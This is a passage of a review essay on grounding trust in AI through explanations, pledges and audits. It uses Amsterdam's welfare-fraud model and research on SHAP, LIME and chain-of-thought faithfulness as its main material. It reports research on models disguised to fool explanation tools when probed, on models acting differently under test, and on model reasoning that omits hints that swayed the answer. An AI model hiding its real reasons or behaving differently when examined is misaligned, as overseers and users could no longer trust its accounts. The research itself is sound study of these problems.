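# Explainability, Policy Commitments and Trust in AI: The Limits of Accountability Through Transparency

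## What it takes for trust in AI to be well grounded

The study of trust in artificial intelligence (AI) spans philosophy, computer science and public policy, and concerns when people have good reason to depend on AI systems and on the organisations that build and run them. The stakes are highest with high-impact AI, meaning AI whose errors can seriously harm people, either through decisions about them (on credit, welfare, medicine or policing) or through what a very capable general model can do. Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the systems that companies build on them.

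Developers and public bodies tend to assure people that an AI system can explain its outputs and that its maker has published principles and safety policies. Critics hold that neither assurance is enough. Jessica Newman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* that explanation may be necessary for trust but is unlikely to suffice without testing, independent audits and liability. She pointed to England, where protests broke out around the country after students learned that an algorithm had set their exam grades partly from their schools' past results, even though the method was easy to understand.

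Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, made a similar argument about promises in September 2026, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*. Anthropic and OpenAI had just committed to giving outside evaluators the same access as an employee and letting them publish without editorial control. Nguyen welcomed this but also wanted a separate body to distribute reviewers' funding and another with legal authority to enforce standards, because AI companies had often paid their own reviewers and hired staff away from them.

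A welfare-fraud score is a number that a computer model attaches to a benefit claim, and officials use it to choose whom to investigate. In *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), Amnesty International linked such scoring to evictions, divorces and mental illness among people the Dutch authorities pursued. The algorithm flagged non-Dutch nationals more often than Dutch ones, and no official meaningfully oversaw it.

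Amsterdam set out to build a better one, called Smart Check. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that later tested it, tells the story in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model whose workings people can inspect, and gave it 15 inputs, none of which was a claimant's gender or ethnic background. Claims that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the claimant's home. The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants, and found that it wrongly selected people of non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with Western passports. Engineers removed most of that gap by reweighting the training data. But when the city used the model on live applications in the summer of 2023, the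 model wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch citizens more often than foreigners. The number of investigations mostly rose, although the city had aimed to reduce it. The city shelved the project in November 2023.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

People rely on alarm clocks without trusting them in any deep sense. The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), illustrated the difference between reliance and trust with Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. For Baier, trust is reliance on another's good will, so it leaves a person open to betrayal. In her account, A trusts B with some valued thing C and allows B some discretion in looking after it. A welfare claimant who trusts the city, for example, trusts it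 with an income and a good deal of privacy.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers accept that trust is reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree about what the factor is. Baier says it is good will. Her critics reply that people trust strangers without presuming good will, and that a confidence trickster relies on a victim's good will without trusting the victim. This disagreement matters little for AI, because whatever the extra factor is, the trusted party has to be competent and willing to do what it is trusted to do.

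The distinction between trust and trustworthiness is important. Trust is an attitude that one party holds, while trustworthiness is a property of the other party, and either can exist without the other. Onora O'Neill complained in *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009) that people debate trust in public constantly but hardly mention trustworthiness. Pollsters can easily find out whom people trust, but this doesn't show who deserves trust. Investors trusted Bernard Madoff with billions, and some parents distrusted a measles vaccine that was safer than the disease. Trustworthiness is harder to observe because, as O'Neill explains, the untrustworthy have to hide what they are. A false promise fails at once if anyone can see through it. Untrustworthy parties will therefore imitate any sign of good faith that is easy to produce.

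O'Neill's view is that a person deciding whom to trust should look for competence, honesty and reliability "in the relevant matters", according to REF's *O'Neill 1*, a summary of her work written for Britain's national assessment of university research. Trustworthiness means actually having those qualities in the matter at hand. For example, a city that is scrupulous with claimants' data can still be very bad at statistics.

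Trust is well grounded when it rests on reasons that would be absent, or weaker, if the trusted party were not trustworthy. In computer science, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) develop a closely related idea in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, calling trust in an AI model "warranted" only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. They imagine a user who trusts a model because it has a polished interface. Polish and accuracy tend to go together, since rich projects can afford both, but if someone secretly spoiled the model's predictions, this user would trust it just as much. The trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model happens to be good. To test whether trust is warranted, they propose measuring users' trust, making the model worse or better, and measuring trust again. The change shows how much of the trust was warranted. They also insist on specifying what people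 are trusting the model to do, since a model can be accurate overall and still treat men and women differently.

(The Stanford Encyclopedia uses "well-grounded" in another sense, for trust that lands on a trustworthy party. A lucky guess passes that test. It does not count as grounded trust here, which depends on the reasons.)

### The system, its maker and its overseers

Whether people can trust an AI system, rather than just rely on it, is an open question. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) ties honesty to trust and finds that leading developers and researchers work from different assumptions. Anthropic treats its model Claude as something a person could trust and that could be honest or dishonest. Yoshua Bengio's safety argument for a "Scientist AI" depends on preventing the system from having agency. A model with 15 inputs doesn't raise this question, because people can only rely on it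 or decline to.

Even when an AI system is highly autonomous, there is a reason to consider the people and organisations around it. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, observes that human operators know in advance that misusing authority may end their career or worse, and that this knowledge influences their decisions beforehand. Engineers can retrain an AI system, restrict its tools or switch it off, but the system has no professional standing to lose, so the people and organisations around it bear the consequences. Trust in people already depends partly on institutions. Confidence in a physician is also confidence in the hospital, the profession and the law, and in DeBardeleben's words, "The institution is part of what we trust." *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) similarly argues that talk of trustworthy machines can hide people's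 responsibility, and that "trust in AI" is better understood as a set of indirect relationships with developers, deployers and lawmakers.

In *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards (2021) extend the argument to the whole system of rules and enforcement that governs every organisation using AI. They argue that this system is what the public can trust or distrust. Most models of trust in AI assume a user who can assess a system, weigh the risk and choose whether to adopt it, but members of the public can rarely do any of this. They often do not know that an AI system is involved, and they cannot opt out of dealing with a welfare office. If Knowles and Richards are right, a bad score in one city is also evidence about the regulators.

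These answers are compatible if each object of trust gets its own question. The question about the system is how well it performs, and for whom. The question about the maker is whether it is competent, honest and reliable, and the question about the overseers is whether they would notice a failure and act on it. Good evidence on one question can be poor evidence on another. For example, Amsterdam looks like a fairly trustworthy maker even though its score was unfit for use, because it tested for bias, handed over its records at once (similar requests elsewhere had taken Lighthouse Reports more than a year of argument) and stopped when the results were bad.

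### Accountability

An AI system cannot answer for itself, so someone has to answer for it. The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), complained that "accountability" had become a dustbin for good intentions and gave it a narrow definition. An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The chapter *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* still divides the relationship into much the same steps: an account, a debate with judgement, and consequences.

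With a welfare score, the actor is the city. Under Bovens's definition, the forum could be a court, the municipal council, an ombudsman or a journalist. The city must give an account to that forum specifically, and the forum must be able to ask it difficult questions. Bovens puts special weight on the possibility of sanctions, which distinguishes being held to account from providing information without commitment, even if nobody ever imposes them. The sanction can be informal, such as bad publicity, and may come from someone other than the forum. An ombudsman, for example, usually exposes a fault and leaves parliament to apply the pressure. Openness alone does not meet the definition, because an organisation can publish a great deal without any forum examining it.

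### Five things people offer as grounds for trust

The Amsterdam score came with some version of each of the following.

- Transparency is making information about a system or an organisation available to outsiders, as the city did when it released code and documentation to reporters.
- An explanation is an account of why the system produced a given output, for instance which of the 15 inputs pushed one claim above 0.56. It is faithful if it reports what in fact determined the score, and unfaithful if it only sounds plausible.
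- A policy commitment is a public statement of what an organisation does or will do, such as the city's undertaking, in its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, to monitor the model closely during the pilot.
- An audit is a systematic, independent examination against stated criteria, using evidence that the auditor has obtained; Lighthouse Reports came near to one in eight months of fairness tests, although privacy law meant that the city had to run some of them and pass back the totals.
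- Trial evidence is the record of how the system performs when people put it to use under observation, here the error rates from the summer of 2023.

A sound explanation and a sound audit can answer different people's questions. In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) build their theory on this difference, defining a system as transparent to a particular person to the degree that its structure can answer that person's legitimate questions. A claimant wants to know why the model flagged her, which the weights of an explainable model can show. An auditor wants to know whether the model wrongly flags women more often than men. Explaining a single score cannot answer that, because the answer depends on what investigators later found about many claimants.

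### The argument

The case against relying on explanations and commitments can now go into five steps.

1. Grounded trust needs evidence that would be different if the system or its maker were untrustworthy.
2. Explanations often would not be different.
3. Policy commitments often would not be different either, unless outsiders can check them and breaking them is costly.
4. Disclosure alone supplies neither the check nor the cost.
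5. So high-impact uses need independent examination and evidence of performance.

The first step follows from the definition of grounded trust. The second and third are empirical claims that hold often, but not always. For example, an explanation showing that a score depended on nationality would be excellent evidence against that score. Jacovi and colleagues accept that explanations can ground trust when the user understands the model's true reasoning and already knows what good reasoning in that field looks like. Claimants rarely meet the second condition. In Amsterdam, the inputs looked harmless, and the city found the bias by counting wrongful flags for each group.

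The Algorithm Register illustrates the third step. In its entry, the city says that the model treats groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it is better than a staff member at picking out claims worth investigating. The pilot supported neither statement. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, nearly two years after shelving the model, and both statements are still there beside the status "out of use". This is probably neglect rather than deceit, but a reader who had only the entry could not tell from these statements whether the model had worked.

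As for disclosure, the city's openness let Lighthouse Reports test the model, but the reporters had to do the testing, and a city that nobody asked would have faced no test. (O'Neill has a broader criticism of transparency, which concerns what the public can do with the information.)

Philosophers of trust might object that a demand for audits can look like a demand to stop trusting. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that, past some point, the more closely people monitor and constrain someone, the less they trust that person. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* rejects the picture of trust as calculated risk and asks for honesty, responsiveness and respect within a relationship. Both points seem right about friends and colleagues, but they have less force for a claimant who never chose the score and will never meet the people who built it. She also has to trust the auditor, who does the monitoring.

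This is the weakest part of the argument. Steps 1 to 4 show that explanations, pledges and disclosure can fall short, but not that audits and trials succeed. Step 1 applies to audits and trials too. Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust based on a model's test results is really trust in how the model was tested. The corrected Amsterdam score did well on past applications and badly on live ones. O'Neill holds that audits are a good basis for trust only when they are done well enough to show who is trustworthy and who is not.

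### How much a piece of evidence is worth

The likelihood ratio puts a number on all this. It is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if the claim is false. To update a belief, one multiplies the odds by the ratio:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 careful developers and 100 careless ones. Of the careful developers, 95 publish a safety pledge, and so do 90 of the careless, since publishing one is easy. Of the 185 developers with a pledge, 95 are careful, or 51 percent, so a pledge is almost no evidence that a developer is careful. Now suppose that an audit passes 90 of the careful developers and only 20 of the careless. Of the 110 that pass, 90 are careful, or 82 percent. If the auditor is lenient and passes 95 of the careful developers and 80 of the careless, the figure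 drops to 54 percent, barely better than for the pledge.

| Evidence (invented figures) | Share of careful developers with it | Share of careless developers with it | Likelihood ratio | Chance the developer is careful, given the evidence | Chance the developer is careful, without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety pledge | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% | 33% |
| Strict audit passed | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 82% | 11% |
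| Lenient audit passed | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 54% | 20% |

As the last column shows, failing even a lenient audit counts against a developer, but passing one counts little in its favor. An observer also learns more from a missing pledge than from a published one.

The result also depends on the starting point. Someone who initially thinks that only one developer in five is careful would put the probability that a developer is careful at about 53 percent after it passes a strict audit, which is a poor basis for handing over a welfare system. A second strict audit would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Starting from even odds, two such passes bring the probability to 95 percent. The second pass may add very little if both auditors work from the same documents or the same company pays them both.

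A pledge, like an audit, becomes more informative when it is harder for careless developers to imitate. If outsiders could detect a breach and the penalty were heavy, many careless developers would choose not to sign. Suppose only 30 in 100 of them still signed, against the same 95 in 100 careful ones. With its wording unchanged, the pledge would then raise the probability that a developer who signs is careful from 50 percent to 76 percent.

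## Whether an explanation is true of the system it explains

An explanation can be clear and believable and still misdescribe the system. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example from American criminal justice, where models predict whether police will arrest a released prisoner again. Most of these models use age and criminal history but not race. Both inputs are correlated with race, so a second model that used race could make the same predictions fairly often. But if someone relied on the second model to tell a defendant "you got a high score because you are black", they would misdescribe how the first model calculated the score.

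The opposite error, in which a model uses race but its explanation may mention only age, is more dangerous. The second step of the argument is that explanations often fail in this way. Some kinds of explanation do so more easily than others.

- A readable model is simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation, so the model is its own explanation.
- Influence scores give each input a number for its share in one output. A separate method, such as LIME or SHAP, computes them afterwards.
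- A counterfactual names a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "with 5,000 more income you would have been approved".
- Written reasons are text that a language model produces about its own answer.

Rudin's best-known readable model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and no arrest for everyone else. Defendants can see which rule applied to them. Amsterdam's explainable boosting machine is readable in a looser sense, because it adds up separate contributions from its inputs and an official can inspect each one. The other three kinds are mainly for black boxes, which are models that are too complicated for anyone to follow or that their owners keep secret.

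### What influence scores leave out

LIME starts from one case, such as a benefit claim. It generates many altered copies of the claim and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum of the inputs to the results, counting the copies closest to the original more heavily. The largest weights in the sum are the explanation. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it, and treats the model's inputs as the players.

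Suppose a fraud model has two inputs, A and B. For one claim, its output is 0.2 with neither input known, 0.5 with only A, 0.3 with only B, and 0.8 with both. An input's Shapley value is the change in output when that input becomes known, averaged over both possible orders.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A first, then B | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| B first, then A | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
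| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The credits add up to 0.6, the difference between 0.2 and 0.8. They show that A raised this claim's score about twice as much as B did.

The averages hide how the inputs interact. A adds 0.3 on its own but 0.5 once B is known. A claimant who subtracts B's credit from her score would expect a score of 0.6 without B, but the model would give 0.5. If the threshold for an investigation were 0.56, as in Amsterdam, she would wrongly conclude that B made no difference to whether she was investigated. Yet under a different model, with outputs of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, the credits would be the same and she would be right, so she cannot tell from the two credits which model she is dealing with.

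An input can also be relevant and still get a credit of zero. If the four outputs were 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, A would lower the score by 0.3 when added first and raise it by 0.3 when added after B. These changes would average to a credit of zero, even though A raises the score from 0.5 to 0.8 for anyone whose B is known.

Most models require a value for every input, so SHAP replaces those treated as "not known" with values from a reference group. The starting figure of 0.2 is therefore an average over that group. A different reference group would change the credits even if the model and the claim stayed the same.

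In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) considered a user who has only the scores and wants to know whether raising an input would raise or lower the model's output. They proved that, for models about as flexible as an ordinary neural network, no way of reading the scores guarantees better results than random guessing, because models that behave in opposite ways can share the same scores. The result covers SHAP and any other method whose scores add up in the same way and which, when the inputs do not interact, scores each input as if it were alone. This is a worst-case theorem, and it doesn't apply to simple linear models, but they also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. A team studying clinical trials had made the mistake of taking Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the trial's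 measure of survival. For such questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again, many times, which is a simpler method.

### Counterfactuals can be true and still mislead

A counterfactual is a statement about the result of rerunning the model with a changed input. If the model approves the same applicant when their income is 5,000 higher, the statement is true, and anyone with access to the model can check it. In this respect counterfactuals are better than influence scores.

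Many different changes would reverse a decision, and the lender chooses which one to mention. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favours one demographic group for no good reason. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan if she had belonged to that group, or if she had earned twice as much. Both statements may be true of the model, but only the first would help her in court. Rudin adds that the smallest change may differ from person to person, since some people would find it easier to pay off a debt than to find a better job, and others the reverse.

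### Explanations made to look innocent

In 2019 two research groups showed that a dishonest company could systematically produce misleading explanations. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) coined the title word for creating a false impression that a model respects ethical values. They imagined a group of customers suing a company. Their program searches for short lists of rules that mostly agree with the company's real model but treat two groups of people more equally than the model does, and the company presents one as its explanation.

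Unfairness here is the difference between the groups in the share of people who get the favourable prediction. On US census data, used to predict high incomes, the real model's unfairness was 0.13. The best rule list agreed with the model on 91 percent of people and had an unfairness of 0.058. On data about reoffending in Florida, unfairness fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but the list agreed with the model on only 75 percent of people, which an alert opponent might notice. Single complaints were easier to deal with. For each of the 2,634 rejected women it tried in the census data, the program found a rule list that had no measurable unfairness and gave her the same outcome as the real model.

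Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, disguised a racially biased model. LIME and SHAP probe a model with artificial cases that tend to look unlike real people, so the researchers trained a detector to tell the two apart. Their model decided by race alone when a case looked real and by a meaningless decoy input when it looked artificial. For one defendant in the Florida data, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 before the disguise and 0.0 after it, while the decoy's weight rose from 0.0 to 0.42.

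Across the held-out defendants, the decoy displaced race as the top factor every time under LIME and 84 percent of the time under SHAP. On real cases the model built to fool LIME made exactly the same decisions as the openly racist one, and the model built to fool SHAP agreed with it 91 percent of the time. A clean LIME report would then be as likely from this racist model as from a harmless one, which is a likelihood ratio of 1. The disguises did not always transfer, however. Models built to fool LIME failed against SHAP, so an examiner who tries several methods has a better chance. (Language models can also behave differently under test, which is a wider problem for anyone who checks them.)

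These were laboratory demonstrations, so they are not evidence that any company has done this. But they show that a person who receives an explanation needs a reason beyond the explanation itself to believe it.

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, explain why a customer of a remote service is in a particularly weak position to check an explanation. A bouncer who turns someone away for their skin color can blame their white shoes, and the person, who is indeed wearing white shoes, cannot prove him wrong. An online lender can likewise make a discriminatory decision, then construct a model that does not discriminate but gives the same answer for this one applicant, and explain that model instead. Such a model is easy to find because, when the answer is yes or no, half of all possible models that do not discriminate give the answer the lender needs for any one applicant. The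 applicant therefore cannot detect the lie from a single explanation.

Comparing several explanations might expose a false one. If a bouncer turns someone away for wearing white shoes but lets in someone else wearing them, his explanation is false. Similarly, a lender's explanation is false if two applicants who are alike in every legitimate respect get different decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan tested how hard such pairs are to find, using neural networks trained on records of 1,000 German bank customers. When they replaced a customer's employment, sex and status, age, and foreigner status with those of another customer, the decision changed only 4.25 percent of the time. They calculated that someone would need to test 160 pairs to be 99 percent confident of finding a contradiction. The standard formula gives about 107, which is still a lot for one rejected applicant. When only sex and status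 were replaced, their figure was 2,555. A lender could also limit how many queries each person may send.

Later work has defined the problem more precisely and solved part of it. According to the 2026 review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, fairwashing remains possible even when everyone can see the model's predictions, if the auditor relies on explanations computed afterwards and does not inspect the model directly. The review also describes attacks that are NP-hard to detect, which means that no known method detects them quickly in every case.

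Cryptography offers a partial solution. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) have a bank commit to its model, fixing the model's internal numbers without revealing them. With each decision, the customer receives an explanation and a mathematical proof that LIME, with agreed settings, computed it from that same model. In their experiments, producing a proof for a neural network took at most a minute and a half, and checking it took 0.12 seconds. The bank can therefore no longer explain one model and decide with another. But the proof shows only that LIME ran correctly. If the bank had committed to a disguised model of the kind that Slack and colleagues built, the proof would still pass, even though LIME would name the decoy feature.

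Explanations are more dependable when the people reading them also built the model and want to find its faults, so a method that serves engineers well can still be a poor basis for a rejected applicant's trust. Rudin mentions a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which indicated the equipment used and not disease. She thinks even an ordinary explanation method would have revealed this. Brookings describes a 2020 study of 20 organisations that used explanations, most of them to help their own engineers check models.

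### Reasons written by a language model

Language models can write out their reasoning step by step, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The text reads like a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers usually test whether it is accurate by introducing something meant to influence the answer and checking whether the text mentions it.

Anthropic published the best-known test of this kind in 2025 as *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the test and repeats its design on more models. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. There are six kinds of hint, including a statement that a professor favours the answer, a statement that the model itself chose it in an earlier conversation, and an answer key that someone obtained without permission.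 If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint has evidently influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought would mention that. In Anthropic's experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning.

Both models are now old. Young tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download, on 498 questions, and collected 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70 percent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size predicted it poorly. The rate also depended on the kind of hint, at 79 percent for the stolen answer key but 36 percent for an answer the model had supposedly given earlier.

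A rough keyword count found the hint in about 87.5 percent of the private reasoning but only 28.6 percent of the final answers, which are the text a user normally sees. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the hint appeared in 93 percent of the reasoning and in none of the answers. A person who asks such a model for advice and reads only the reply would often not learn what decided it.

These percentages depend on the test and the scoring method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 percent in Anthropic's test and 75 percent in Young's, which used more explicit hints and broader criteria for what counted as an acknowledgement. Even on identical cases, one automated judge classified 70 percent of the reasoning as faithful, while another procedure classified 83 percent as faithful. For Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 68 and 99 percent.

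Researchers also measure faithfulness in different ways. Some edit the written steps and see whether the answer changes, while others make the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, trained models to do better on one of these measures and found that the benefit carried over unevenly to the other. This difference in what is measured may also explain an apparent conflict over the effect of model size. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) finds that larger models follow their written steps more closely. This fits with the hint results, since a model can follow every step it writes and still leave out what led it to write them.

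Models' explanations can be unfaithful even without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary questions and found that models sometimes gave the same yes-or-no answer to two questions that require opposite answers, with a different argument for each. Models trained to reason at length did better, though not perfectly.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (October 2026) examined tasks in which models were supposed to stay faithful to a source text but often departed from it. GPT-4o's reasoning typically discussed the document's structure without mentioning the departure. Claude usually argued in its reasoning that the source was misinformation, then departed from it in the output. The paper describes Claude's pattern as more dangerous, because someone who reads the reasoning without the original instruction sees only a responsible-looking argument.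 But Claude's reasoning seems better than GPT-4o's as an explanation, since it at least gives a reason for what the model did. The complaint about Claude is that it did the wrong task.

A model's statement that it is choosing an answer because a professor favours it is still strong evidence of that influence, but reasoning that doesn't mention the professor is weaker evidence that there was none. Suppose an observer initially thinks it equally likely that a hint did or did not sway the model. At Young's average of 70 percent, reasoning that doesn't mention the hint would lower the probability of influence from 50 percent to 23 percent at best. For Seed-1.6-Flash, the probability would fall only to 38 percent.

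Outsiders often cannot read the reasoning of the strongest models. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (September 2026) points out that companies hide the raw chains of thought of their closed models. To work around this, the researchers gave models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a tool for writing down intermediate steps. These steps may have been rationalisations, and the researchers could compare them with native reasoning only on open models. Astra worked out elementary steps internally and wrote down only the crucial ones, which is efficient but leaves less for anyone to check.

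### Using readable models instead

Rudin would avoid most of these problems by not using black boxes for high-stakes decisions. Her main argument is that an explanation of a black box "must be wrong" somewhere. If the explanatory model reproduced the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. If the two agree 90 percent of the time, the explanation is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows which one. This argument is convincing for models that approximate other models, but less convincing for a counterfactual, which can be true of one decision without describing the rest of the system.

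Rudin calls the usual objection to readable models, that they are less accurate, a myth, at least for tables of meaningful data. She compares her three rules with COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use. The two have similar error rates on defendants from Broward County, Florida, although COMPAS takes in more than 130 factors. Using more factors also creates more chances for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, nearly three out of four forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later restatement, extends the claim about accuracy to image recognition.

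Newer comparisons give her partial support. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no consistent winner for yes-or-no predictions, so an organisation may have to try several. They did not test black boxes, but they cite a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a general trade-off. *XNNTab* (2025) tested both readable methods and black boxes on seven datasets, scoring them on a scale where 1 is perfect. On one dataset, a black box made of many decision trees scored 0.815, slightly above the 0.787 of a single readable tree. On another, the gap was larger, at 0.638 to 0.448. The paper's own network, which it classes as readable, scored 0.634 on that second dataset, but on a third it scored 0.878 against a black box's 0.942.

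The choice therefore has to be made case by case, and Rudin's policy proposals allow for this. Her stronger proposal would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes uses whenever a readable model performs equally well. The weaker one would only require anyone who introduces a black box to report how well readable methods do on the same task. That seems hard to object to, and it would force organisations to try readable methods. She admits that companies have little reason to do so voluntarily, because it is hard to charge for three rules that anyone can copy.

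A readable model guarantees a faithful explanation, but the model itself can still be bad. Amsterdam's model was readable and still flagged the wrong people. General-purpose language models have no readable substitute, so the proposal covers scores for credit, bail or welfare but not frontier AI.

### Looking inside, or building the reasons in

When nobody can read how a model reaches its answers, researchers can examine its internal activity directly. Young mentions work that looks inside models for information, missing from their written reasoning, about whether an answer is correct. Such methods might reveal what the text omits, but they require access to the model's internals, which outsiders lack for closed models. Finding information inside a model also doesn't prove that the model used it, so researchers still have to change that information and see whether the output changes.

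The same test works on written reasons. *Position* (2026) proposes altering the factors that a chain of thought called decisive, checking whether the model then behaves as its reasoning implied, and training models to pass. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) applied a test of this sort to systems that match patients to clinical trials. When a system rejected a patient, the researchers edited the record so that the stated reasons no longer held, and ran the system again. If those had been the real and complete reasons, the patient should now have qualified. With ordinary language-model systems this happened in only 27 to 65 percent of cases. (A clinician judged about 80 percent of a sample of the edits valid, so faulty edits account for some of the failures.)

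The researchers then built a system, VERDICT, in which the reasons given are always those that produced the decision. A language model translates the trial's entry rules and the patient's record into logical formulas. A solver, a conventional program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together, makes the decision. It also finds the smallest set of facts that would have to change to reverse the decision. Within the formulas, changing those facts always reverses it. VERDICT records what it assumed where the patient's record lacked information, so that a doctor can overrule an assumption.

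This did not reduce accuracy. On 363 pairs of patients and trials, VERDICT scored 0.828 on a measure that combines missed and mistaken matches, compared with 0.776 for the best ordinary system using the same language model. In a blind comparison with one rival system on 16 cases, a clinician preferred VERDICT's rationale 13 times and never preferred the rival's. The comparison relied on one clinician and a small sample, and the patient records were synthetic.

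The method suits decisions that follow written rules, such as eligibility for a trial or a benefit. It is less useful to a city that wants to predict which claims are worth investigating, because no rule exists to translate until a model has learned one from data. The guarantee also applies only after the translation. VERDICT's results differed from the official judgement on 59 of the 363 pairs. The researchers traced 31 of these differences to the handling of missing information and 10 to misread text. If the language model misses a kidney test in the record, the solver may reject a patient who qualifies, and the rationale will still faithfully describe how the solver reached that decision.

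## Whether explanations help people rely on AI only when it is right

A doctor who reads a faithful rationale from a system like VERDICT still has to notice that the kidney test is missing. Most high-stakes AI also relies on a person to notice such problems. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Buijsman (2026) notes in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that organisations most visibly provide this oversight by having the AI advise while a person decides. In that arrangement, even a faithful explanation is useful only if it helps the person judge the advice.

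Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, define reliance as behaviour, meaning whether a person follows or overrides an AI's recommendation. Someone short of time may therefore rely on a system they distrust. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, under-reliance is rejecting right advice, and appropriate reliance is following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

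### An example with 100 cases

In this invented example, an official makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with advice from an AI that is right in 80 of them. She follows correct advice 80 percent of the time and wrong advice 50 percent of the time. She therefore gets 74 cases right, 64 by following correct advice and 10 by rejecting wrong advice.

Now the AI starts to explain its advice, and she finds it more persuasive. She follows the advice 90 percent of the time when it is right and 60 percent of the time when it is wrong. Her accuracy rises to 80 percent, but she also accepts 12 of the AI's errors instead of 10.

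| Cases where the AI is right | Explanation | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | No | 64 | 10 | 10 | 74 |
| 80 | Yes | 72 | 12 | 8 | 80 |
| 40 | No | 32 | 30 | 30 | 62 |
| 40 | Yes | 36 | 36 | 24 | 60 |

If the AI is right in only 40 cases, the same explanation lowers her accuracy from 62 to 60. The general rule, where p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, is:

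change in accuracy = p × (rise in following right advice) − (1 − p) × (rise in following wrong advice)

Both rises are 10 percentage points here, so the explanation helps whenever the AI is right more than half the time. Nobody would knowingly use a system that is right in 40 percent of yes-or-no cases, since doing the opposite of its advice would work better. But a system that is accurate overall can be this inaccurate on one kind of case or for one group of people, and a human overseer is supposed to catch those cases.

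Even the rise to 80 only matches what the AI would have scored without her. A different explanation could also have produced the same accuracy. If she still followed 80 percent of right advice but only 20 percent of wrong advice, she would again get 80 cases right, but she would accept 4 of the AI's errors instead of 12 and reject 16 pieces of good advice instead of 8. An experiment that reports only accuracy cannot distinguish these two explanations, although the difference might matter a great deal to a hospital. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore separates how often people follow an AI from how well they tell one case from another.

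### Errors that people missed with the explanation in front of them

Regulatory guidance had called for AI models to include explanations so that users could catch errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help users do this. They recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and showed them descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

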